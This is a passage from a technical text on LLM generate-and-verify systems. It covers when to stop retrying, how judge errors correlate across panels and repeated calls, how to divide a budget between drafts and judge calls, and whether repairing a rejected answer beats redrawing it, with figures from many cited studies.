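Above c = 3.3, even the first attempt loses value, and the system shouldn't answer these messages with this generator and judge. Below c = 0.24, there is no limit on retries, because accepted replies to hard messages are still right 19% of the time, often enough to justify continuing. If the generator could never answer the hard messages, precision would keep falling toward zero, and any c above zero would produce a limit. Real workloads often contain such prompts, like the 44 MATH problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved.

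The calculation leaves out what each attempt costs to run. With c = 0.5, the third attempt adds only 0.017 for each message that reaches it, so if a draft and its judge call cost more than that, the limit drops to two. Late attempts may also cost more than early ones, since *Give Up to Get More* (2026), which studies how to divide attempts across inputs, found that inputs with lower pass rates produce longer outputs.

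A judge's acceptance rates may vary with difficulty too. Iyengar reports that a model judge of code changes was more lenient on easy issues. Measuring precision directly at each attempt is therefore better than computing it from average rates. A team that has labeled a pool of candidates for each prompt can replay them in random order, stop each replay at the first acceptance, and record the attempt number and whether the accepted answer was correct.

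### The experiments with unit tests

Stroebl and colleagues ran this kind of replay in 2024, with unit tests as the judge. They used HumanEval and MBPP, which are sets of short Python programming tasks with a few tests per task, and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They accepted or rejected programs with the original tests and measured true quality with the extended ones. They drew at least 200 programs per task and model for HumanEval+ and 50 for MBPP+.

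Among the programs that passed, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families, and it implies a limit on retries. No number of attempts will let a weak model catch up with a strong one if the weak model's accuracy among accepted programs is lower than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. Several of the models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

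To find the best limit, the researchers gave a correct program a value of 1 and tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for a wrong one, with no penalty for computation. If nothing passed within K attempts, the result counted as 0. They shuffled the 200 programs for each HumanEval task 1,000 times and averaged the results for every K up to 200.

If wrong programs carry no penalty, more attempts never hurt. With a penalty, the best number of attempts, K, was often below 10, and at a penalty of 4 it was at most 5 for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At high enough penalties, the best K was zero. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with K because most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model.

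The rise was dramatic for Llama-3.1-70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command families, whose best K was much higher, especially when the penalty for a wrong program was low. The researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference. This is a good reason not to copy someone else's limit, even on the same benchmark.

The researchers also fitted a model with two difficulty levels, as in the shop example. For Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of tasks were easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give a precision of 84% on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third, so the stopping rule allows three attempts at a cost of 0.7, two at a cost of 1 and one at a cost of 2. This fits the researchers' finding that the best K was never above 3. At a cost of 10, the best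 K was zero for almost all the models they studied.

Programs that wrongly passed were also worse in other ways. In separate runs, the researchers asked for a particular naming style, a comment on every line, or short lines and functions. Programs that passed only the original tests followed these instructions less often than correct programs did, for every model and every measure. The researchers read ten such programs and found logical errors, neglected edge cases and slow code. One function, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

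People wrote the study's tests, which accepted every correct program, whereas a model judge also rejects some good answers. The models are old and the tasks are short. The researchers also assumed how much harm a wrong program does, because they had no evidence from any real deployment. The particular values of K depend on these conditions, but the mechanism doesn't.

### Later tests, including model judges

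Iyengar repeated part of the analysis on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests and reports that the tests accepted a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. On HumanEval+, the share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This can be true alongside the seemingly opposite finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong rather than the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. Then 3% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% for a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. The strong model's figure is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

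Judges that give scores show a similar pattern, which a team can correct. On MATH-500, with 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B met a fixed passing score more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A passing score set for one generator can therefore be too lenient for the one that replaces it.

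Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test with prompted judges in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. The judge reasons in writing and then labels an answer correct or incorrect. They measure a judge's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, which is its acceptance precision minus the generator's accuracy, or a/s − p. To check this measure, they paired each of 12 generators with each of 12 judges and redrew until the judge accepted, up to ten attempts. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with ten attempts than with three, as the formula implies.

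Precision calculated over a whole data set can overstate the gain from redrawing when difficulty varies. In the shop example, the judge's precision on a single round of drafts is 77% and the generator's accuracy is 42.5%, so the verifier gain is 34 points. With unlimited redrawing, 95% of the final replies to easy messages are correct, but only 19% of those to hard messages are. The average is 57%, a gain of only 14 points. The first-round gain is larger because easy messages supply most of the replies accepted in that round.

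Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judges in other families. Among tasks, mathematical and logical ones gained most. As models became better at solving problems, they also became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while writing, so a second check by the same model finds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For a redrawing system, these findings are a stronger reason to use a judge from another family than the self-preference results were, because they concern t and f directly.

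### Caps in current practice

Documented caps on retries vary widely. Anthropic's hosted agents allow 3 rounds by default and 20 at most. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalog of ways to combine language models with explicit rules, gives a dialogue step one more try after a reply in the wrong format. Research set-ups set their own caps and also differ in what they do when no output passes.

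| System or study | Attempts | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|
| Handschuh and colleagues, format errors | 2 | Stops as "interrupted" and records the reason |
| Lu and colleagues | 10 | Returns the last attempt |
| Dorner and colleagues | 25 | Returns nothing, which counts as wrong |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, batch version | Size of the batch | Returns any one of the answers |
| DSPy's BestOfN | Set by the developer | Returns the highest-scoring attempt |

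When designers give a reason for a cap, it is usually operational. Dorner and colleagues chose 25 "for practicality". In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends a budget of turns for any loop that could retry forever, and warns that unrestricted retries add load just when a service has lost capacity. Jarmak labels the monograph's table of starting values for a new system "author defaults, not transferred effect estimates". These are sensible reasons to have a cap, but a vendor's default can't account for what a wrong answer costs a particular user. In the shop example, that cost lowers the best limit from three attempts to one.

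Retry caps are also hard to find and compare. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, point out that the software around an agent often mixes retry logic with prompts, parsers and test scripts. They propose moving such policy, including when the agent may retry and what ends a run, into a short readable document. For one coding agent, the policy took 2,900 tokens, compared with 60,100 for the code that had contained it. Even without adopting their system, a team can record in one place its retry limit, the reason for it and what happens when the limit is reached.

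### What to do at the limit

The team must also decide what the customer gets when the judge has rejected every attempt. A common fallback is to return the best reply so far, but this works badly in the shop example. After two attempts, 32% of messages have no accepted reply, and 91% of those are hard. A random rejected reply to one of these messages is correct less than 4% of the time. Even a perfect choice between the two rejected replies would find a correct one for only 6% of these messages. With c = 1, two attempts followed by abstaining are worth 0.29 per message. Sending a random rejected reply instead lowers the value to about zero, and sending the better of the two would lower it to 0.01 at most, so the fallback cancels the judge's contribution.

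In general, a rejected reply is worth sending only if its chance of being correct is above the same threshold, c/(1 + c). This can happen when c is close to zero, as with a draft that a writer will edit anyway, or when the judge rejects many good answers. If quality is a matter of degree, the highest-scoring attempt is often better than nothing. A benchmark that scores a missing answer as wrong also sets c to zero, so falling back on a rejected reply looks harmless there.

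Abstaining earns nothing in these calculations, but a person who takes over the message can often do better. Suppose handing over is worth h, which is the value of the person's answer minus the cost of their time. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if

π > (c + h)/(1 + c)

With h = 0.5 and c = 1, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, and the limit falls from two attempts to one. With c = 2, the threshold is 83%, and the message should go straight to a person. A good alternative to the assistant is therefore a reason to retry less. But retrying less sends more messages to the staff, who receive half of all messages when the limit is a single attempt.

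Handschuh and colleagues describe a pattern in which an officer decides the unresolved cases, with the model's assessment attached only as a note. The shop could likewise give a person the rejected drafts and the judge's objections. In another of their patterns, each check can make the outcome stricter but never looser, and doubtful cases wait for a person. They report results from a hackathon entry that used this second pattern to pay invoices. Of 300 synthetic invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone paid 178 and the coded checks alone paid 89. When both had to approve, the system paid none of them, but it held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. On a separate blind test, run before the team added further checks, 29 of 600 bad invoices got through. In the terms used here, the second check cut f sharply and barely lowered t, though the data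 were synthetic and the entrants measured the results themselves.

A technical failure, such as a timeout or an unreadable reply from the judge, differs from a rejection because it gives no information about the answer. Handschuh and colleagues describe a system that recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes", so every outage produced a series of false acceptances. The safe default is to treat an unjudged answer as not accepted. Jarmak advises recording a failure of the test environment as a separate kind of error, which blocks the work and allows another run without counting against the candidate. Such reruns need their own cap, because they don't indicate how hard the prompt is.

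The limit also needs checking after launch. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating several models, keeps estimating each judge's acceptance rates while the system runs. If t/f drifts toward 1, the system gives that judge less weight, adds new checks and abstains more readily. A shop could do this on a small scale by having staff label a random sample of accepted replies each week, grouped by attempt number. If precision on the second attempt falls below the threshold, the shop should stop making a second attempt.

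Jarmak also recommends scoring solved tasks separately from submitted ones, and including tasks on which the right response is to abstain. The monograph cites an analysis of 1,750 coding-agent runs in which one model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. A dashboard that showed only how often the loop ended with an answer would have put that model at 100%.

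## Dividing a budget between candidates and judge calls

A team with a fixed budget can generate more drafts or spend more on judging each one. Suppose a draft and a judge call each cost the shop one unit. With 12 units per message, the system can write six drafts and judge each once, or write three and take a majority vote of three judge calls on each. Either way, it sends one of the accepted drafts at random. As in the earlier example of a difficult message, 30% of drafts are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones.

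The better split depends on the budget's size and on whether repeated judge calls make independent errors. The table gives the share of messages that receive a correct reply if the errors are independent, and if every later call repeats the first verdict.

| Budget | Drafts | Calls per draft | Independent verdicts | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 59% | 52% |
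| 24 | 12 | 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 24 | 6 | 3 | 75% | 63% |

With 24 units and independent verdicts, the vote halves false acceptances, which justifies generating six fewer drafts. If the verdicts are identical, the extra calls add nothing. Real judges fall between these two cases. The team could also spend the money on a second judge or a second generator, or change the passing mark, which costs nothing.

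### How many independent verdicts a panel is worth

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces noise only as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority label from 100 people. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Five judges were already equivalent to 2.0. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.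 The panel's vote matched the best single judge on this task and did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others. People disagree on many of the test items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer judges. These results are for 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote |
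|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of these plus three Gemini models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The largest panel had the highest effective number, but three strong judges voted more accurately. The effective number measures redundancy, so vote accuracy is a better basis for choosing a panel. Using judges from different vendors did not help much either. The errors of frontier models from different vendors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the Gemini models.

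Mistakes in the reference labels could explain part of the high correlation among the strongest judges. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, any two judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation for their open models, but those models make so many errors of their own that label mistakes matter less.

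Weighting the judges helps if they differ in quality, because it reduces the influence of poor judges, but it doesn't remove the errors that good judges share. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 judges and reward models, whose success rates at picking answers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weights learned from a full set of labels beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Learning them from labels for only 1% of the questions lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average. Their system, Weaver, therefore estimates each judge's accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree, but it assumes that their errors are independent once the correctness of the answer is known. Kohli tried weighted votes on judges of similar quality and recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

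### When a majority vote lowers precision

Asking the same judge again usually adds even less new information than asking a different one. A majority vote also amplifies whichever verdict the judge gives most often. If the judge accepts a wrong answer in 75% of calls, a majority of nine calls will accept it 95% of the time, compared with only 5% of the time if the judge accepts it in 25% of calls.

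Let T₁ and F₁ be the judge's true and false acceptance rates with one call, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls. Acceptance precision depends on the ratio of false to true acceptances, so for a given prompt the vote lowers precision exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

The vote does harm if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar proves this condition and tests it on Weaver's data, which contain 100 Llama-3.1-70B answers to each question and verdicts from eight model judges. Each judge call went to one of the eight at random.

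On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine calls instead of using one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The vote multiplied false acceptances by about 1.05 and true ones by only 1.03, so if half of the answers are correct, precision falls from 0.931/(0.931 + 0.507), or 64.7%, to 0.955/(0.955 + 0.534), or 64.1%. This happens because nearly all the judges found many of the same wrong answers convincing, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

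These rates are averages, but the condition applies to each question separately. On 61% of the MATH-500 questions, nine calls lowered the highest precision that further draws could reach, but the average over all questions hardly changed. The measured success rate moved by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls were useless rather than harmful.

On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the same change cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true ones by 7%. Nine calls raised success by 1.2 points with 4 answers per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. These gains are not adjusted for the eight extra calls per answer.

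Voting can improve precision even when it increases false acceptances, provided it also accepts enough additional correct answers. In one of Iyengar's examples, taking many votes raises the false acceptance rate from 47% to 60%. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers with or without voting, precision falls from 56% to 50%. But if a single call accepts each correct answer 60% of the time, taking enough votes leads to all of them being accepted, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

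### Requiring every call to accept

A stricter rule accepts an answer only if all k judge calls accept it. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how correlation between the calls weakens this rule. In the example below, half of the answers are correct, the judge never rejects a correct answer, and a single call accepts 30% of wrong answers.

| Calls that must accept | Precision, independent calls | Precision, correlation of 0.3 |
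|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Each call removes the wrong answers that are easiest to catch, so a growing share of the wrong answers that remain are ones the judge tends to accept. If the judge accepts the same 10% of wrong answers on every call, precision in this example can never exceed 91%.

Real judges also reject correct answers. If an answer must pass three independent calls that each accept 90% of correct answers, only 73% of correct answers would pass all three, and the system would need more drafts to compensate. If few correct answers pass almost every time, precision can rise and then fall as the team adds calls.

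A team can measure the correlation by running the judge twice on each wrong answer in the pilot. In Han's example, two independent calls would both accept 9% of wrong answers (0.3 × 0.3), while two correlated calls would both accept 15.3%. The test has to use the generator's own wrong answers, because a judge that catches planted errors may still miss the errors the generator makes.

### Adding a second generator

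Candidates from the same generator share blind spots too. With a perfect judge, moving a small part of the budget to a second generator helps if that model does better on the prompts the first one still fails. The second model can help even if it is weaker on average.

On MATH, the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, and both models solved 38 of the 128 problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two would have raised the success rate by 5 points if their failures had been independent, but Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points.

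A team without a reliable judge can also spend the budget on training. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), training a small model on problems it generated from a target programming problem raised its success by 35 points.

### A fixed rule for dividing the budget

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked how to divide computation between S solutions and V checks of each. If a check is λ times as long as a solution and the same model does both jobs, the total is proportional to

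S · (1 + λV)

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a plain majority vote over final answers worked better on a small compute budget than selection by a fine-tuned judge. The judge needed 8 times as much computation to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. Comparisons at an equal number of solutions did not show this because they left out the computation used for judging.

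Singhi and colleagues found that as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. In their fitted power laws, the exponent for solutions is 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks. With exponents of 0.57 and 0.39, a budget 16 times as large would cover about five times as many solutions and three times as many checks of each. But the GPQA and MATH-500 results show that the value of another check varies greatly between tasks, so a fixed rule can work on one task and fail on another.

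### Planning from a pilot

SPLIT, which Iyengar presented in October 2026, instead uses labeled examples to choose how to divide the budget. The study used only public data from seven benchmarks, 26 models and 175 software agent systems. The data included up to 10,000 answers per problem for MATH and CodeContests, and 22 attempts by one agent at each of 492 SWE-bench Verified issues. Iyengar also ran 80,403 CodeContests programs to get verdicts from the public tests and correctness labels from the full test set.

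For each allocation test, SPLIT used half of the tasks as a pilot, usually with 32 labeled answers per task. The pilot was used to estimate how difficulty varies, how often generators fail on the same tasks, how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers, and how closely repeated verdicts agree. A planner then used these estimates in the success formula for redrawing to predict the result of every option the budget allowed. The options used one generator or a pair, and varied the number of drafts, the number of judge calls (from one to nine), and the passing mark. Iyengar tested the planner's choice on the other half of the tasks.

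The table gives each choice's *regret*, which is how many percentage points it fell below the best option in hindsight, averaged over budgets. Iyengar simulated the judge for MATH, used the public tests for CodeContests, and used the eight model judges for the other two.

| Method | MATH | CodeContests | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.46 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
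| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Always one judge call | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

SPLIT came close to the best option every time, but simple rules sometimes did as well. On MATH-500, the adapted rule was slightly better, and always making one call was only 0.04 points worse. On CodeContests, SPLIT's advantage over always using the strongest generator could have been due to chance, and under two of the five pricing schemes tested, always using the strongest generator scored about half a point higher.

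The 12-point losses on MATH make fixed rules look riskier than they are. They occurred at budgets too small for even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the rules returned nothing. A sensible team would have switched to a smaller model.

On SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT chose how strict to make the passing mark. Filtering a single attempt lowers the success rate there, so SPLIT skipped the judge for one attempt, used a lenient mark for two, and used a stricter mark for four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed mark of 0.5. That result required letting the judge's accuracy vary between issues. A version that used one accuracy estimate for all issues had a regret of 2.36, only slightly better than the fixed mark. When SPLIT chose between the two versions automatically, its regret was 0.56.

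Average acceptance rates also gave the planner a poor estimate for GPQA. With 64 answers per question, they predicted that nine calls would add 10.0 points, about twice the real gain of 4.8. Averaging over the pilot's questions and answers, using each answer's own verdicts, predicted 4.6.

Predictions don't have to be very accurate to lead to a good choice. On MATH, the largest prediction error averaged 11 points, but most of the error was common to all the options, so their order barely changed. A pilot is therefore more reliable for choosing between splits than for predicting a success rate.

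The support assistant's team could more simply compare splits on its existing pilot, which contains 200 prompts with 16 labeled candidates each. Running the judge three times on every candidate takes 9,600 calls and no new labels. For each split that fits the budget, the team draws that many candidates at random, takes one verdict or the majority of three, and checks whether a randomly chosen accepted reply is correct. It picks the best split on half of the prompts and confirms it on the other half. This replay preserves any correlation in the judge's verdicts, so the team doesn't need to model it.

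On CodeContests, Iyengar also stopped work on a task once a program was accepted and gave the saved computation to tasks that still had no accepted program. In simulations, this raised success by an average of 0.56 points over the fixed plan, matching the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. Choosing a new generator after each rejection did not reliably improve success further.

These results come from old models. The MATH and CodeContests answers come from Llama 3 and Gemma models, and the judges and reward models for MATH-500 and GPQA have at most 72 billion parameters. Current judges may need a different number of calls on either set of questions. The correlations among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 suggest that shared errors will still limit the benefit of extra calls.

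### Measuring again when the generator changes

A better generator makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a judge to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both generators and judges in *Variation in Verification*. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it.

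As with the unit tests earlier, this is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that stronger models' accepted programs are less often wrong, because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose the Llama model is right half the time and the Qwen model 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
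| Wrong | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong and accepted | 160 | 83 |
| Correct and accepted | 475 | 855 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 32% | 83% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 25% | 9% |

The Qwen model's accepted answers are still more reliable than the Llama model's, but judging adds less. The precision of accepted answers is 25 points above the generator's accuracy for the Llama model and only 1 point above it for the Qwen model. Even if three judge calls per draft were worthwhile with the old generator, a single call may not be worthwhile with the new one.

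Paying for a stronger judge might not restore the gain. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over a small Qwen judge shrank as generators improved, because both judges missed more errors. With a weaker generator, a good judge can save money. On one group of 181 problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

If the shop switched from the Llama model to the Qwen model and still assumed the old false acceptance rate of 32%, it would expect about 4% of accepted replies to be wrong, but the real figure would be 9%. Iyengar found that resetting the passing mark can correct this kind of drift in reward models. A judge that only answers yes or no has no passing mark to reset, so the team needs new labels whenever the generator changes.

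A strong generator also makes the false acceptance rate harder to measure. Two hundred labeled drafts from the Qwen model would include only about 20 wrong ones, so the margin of error would be about 16 points. The judge would accept about 188 of the 200, which is enough to measure the share of accepted replies that are wrong to within about 4 points. That share is more useful for deciding whether to keep sending accepted replies.

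## Repairing a rejected answer

Unlike a redraw, a repair can keep what was right about a rejected answer. For example, the assistant can add a missing deadline and leave the rest alone. But if the judge was wrong to reject the answer, a repair can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Fixing and breaking

Let α be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. If a share q of the answers is right and the system revises all of them, the new share is

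q(new) = q·(1 − β) + (1 − q)·α

Gains and losses balance at q = α/(α + β), which is 0.75 when α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. At these rates, a system that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.66 after one round, while one that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.81. If the rates stay the same, each further round closes 40% of the remaining gap, so both systems approach 0.75.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for open-weight models that revised their own answers without outside feedback. Two of the models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, yet one improved and the other got worse.

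| | Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school math | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed (α) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers broken (β) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Balance point | 65% | 87% |
| Right after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |

The larger model made a much smaller share of its right answers wrong, but it had few wrong ones to fix. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

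The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, and prompts that pushed harder for a new answer changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Self-correction without feedback

Early studies of unaided self-correction were mostly discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Jie Huang and others, found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way (recounted in Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026). In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and others argued that many positive results came from unfair comparisons or impractical set-ups. Some reported gains had depended on feedback based on the correct answers,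 which a deployed system doesn't have.

Stav and colleagues tested newer models on several kinds of task. The table gives α and β, calculated from their counts, for three of these: finding values that make a logical formula true, solving multiple-choice reasoning problems from BBEH, and answering expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Logical formulas: fixed / broken | BBEH: fixed / broken | Expert questions: fixed / broken |
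|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 1% | 27% / 23% | 18% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

Gemini Pro's 100% means little, because the model got only 3% of the formulas wrong at first. The other models also did well on formulas, where a model can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. (The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the third.)

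The expert questions offer no such check. Claude Haiku was right again only 23% of the time after a right answer, and right 12% of the time after a wrong one. Its second answer therefore depended little on whether the first was right, much like a fresh draw. Because its initial accuracy was 11%, it had few right answers to lose, and accuracy rose to 13.5%. The study did not compare revision with redrawing, so some of the gains may come simply from a second attempt.

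Some apparent corrections only change the format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates cases where a program could read both the original and revised answers from cases where it could read only one. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, nearly all the change in accuracy came from answers becoming readable or unreadable, and provisional results for a much larger model were similar. Llama-3.1-8B's initial score of 17.4% on grade-school math is low enough to suggest the same problem, since Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong. If format is the problem, using a better parser or asking the model to restate its answer is safer than asking it to reconsider.

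A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at fixing its own mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that GPT-3.5, which solved 66% of a set of math problems, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model that solved 94% corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to fix. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and fixed about five, so the difference could be due to chance.

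### Revising only what the judge rejects

If the system revises only rejected answers, most right answers are safe. With true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f, the share of right answers after one round is

q(new) = q − q·(1 − t)·β + (1 − q)·(1 − f)·α

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the system that starts at 0.85 loses 0.0085 and gains 0.036, so it rises to 0.88 instead of falling to 0.81. If it keeps judging and repairing until the judge accepts, with the same rates in every round, it ends at 0.93. It can't reach 1 because the judge accepts some wrong answers in each round.

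Whether repair helps depends on what share of the rejected answers were already right. In this example, repair does as much harm as good when that share is 75%. When the generator is right 85% of the time, the share is 41%, so repair helps. If the generator were right 97% of the time, the share would be 80%, and repair would do more harm than good. The crossover is at 96% accuracy, so upgrading the generator can make a useful repair step harmful even if the judge and the repair rates don't change.

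A classifier can also be used to decide whether to revise, based on the first answer's confidence and format. Zhang tried this with mixed results. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model revised everything, and 86.0% with the classifier. On a causal-reasoning task, revising everything raised another Qwen model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier accuracy stayed at 56.1%. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every setting that the classifiers had been tested on fresh data.

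The same model applies to redrawing, which replaces the rejected answer with a fresh draft. If a fresh draft is right with probability p, redrawing fixes a wrong answer with probability p and breaks a right one with probability 1 − p. Repair breaks fewer right answers than redrawing if β is below 1 − p, but it fixes more wrong ones only if α is above p.

Prompts whose drafts are rejected tend to be hard, which lowers p. In the shop's earlier mix of easy and hard messages, a fresh draft after one rejection is right 23% of the time, and about 8% of the rejected drafts are right. With β = 0.1, repair beats redrawing if it fixes more than 17% of the wrong drafts.

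### Redraw against repair in experiments

A repair loop can look effective simply because it allows more attempts. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of repair from the effect of extra attempts in tests of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short programming tasks. After each failure, the model tried again, up to eight times. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

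| Added to the original task after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (redraw) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with test results raised the success rate 12.2 points above that of a single attempt, and redrawing raised it 18.3 points. Redrawing also produced the fewest output tokens at every model size. At 7B, the differences from redrawing were not statistically significant.

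The likely cause is anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% for redraws. Showing the failed program did less harm to models whose first attempts were better. Verma found the same pattern in a second model family.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, ran a similar experiment on theorem proving, where the proof checker Lean decides whether a proof is valid. They gave 167 difficult problems to Qwen3.6-27B with its reasoning mode off and 137 to the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each problem came with one fixed failed proof, and each model made four independent attempts under each condition. All the conditions below include an instruction to produce a correct, complete proof.

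| Added to the theorem and instruction | Qwen: problems solved | DeepSeek-Prover: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (redraw) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

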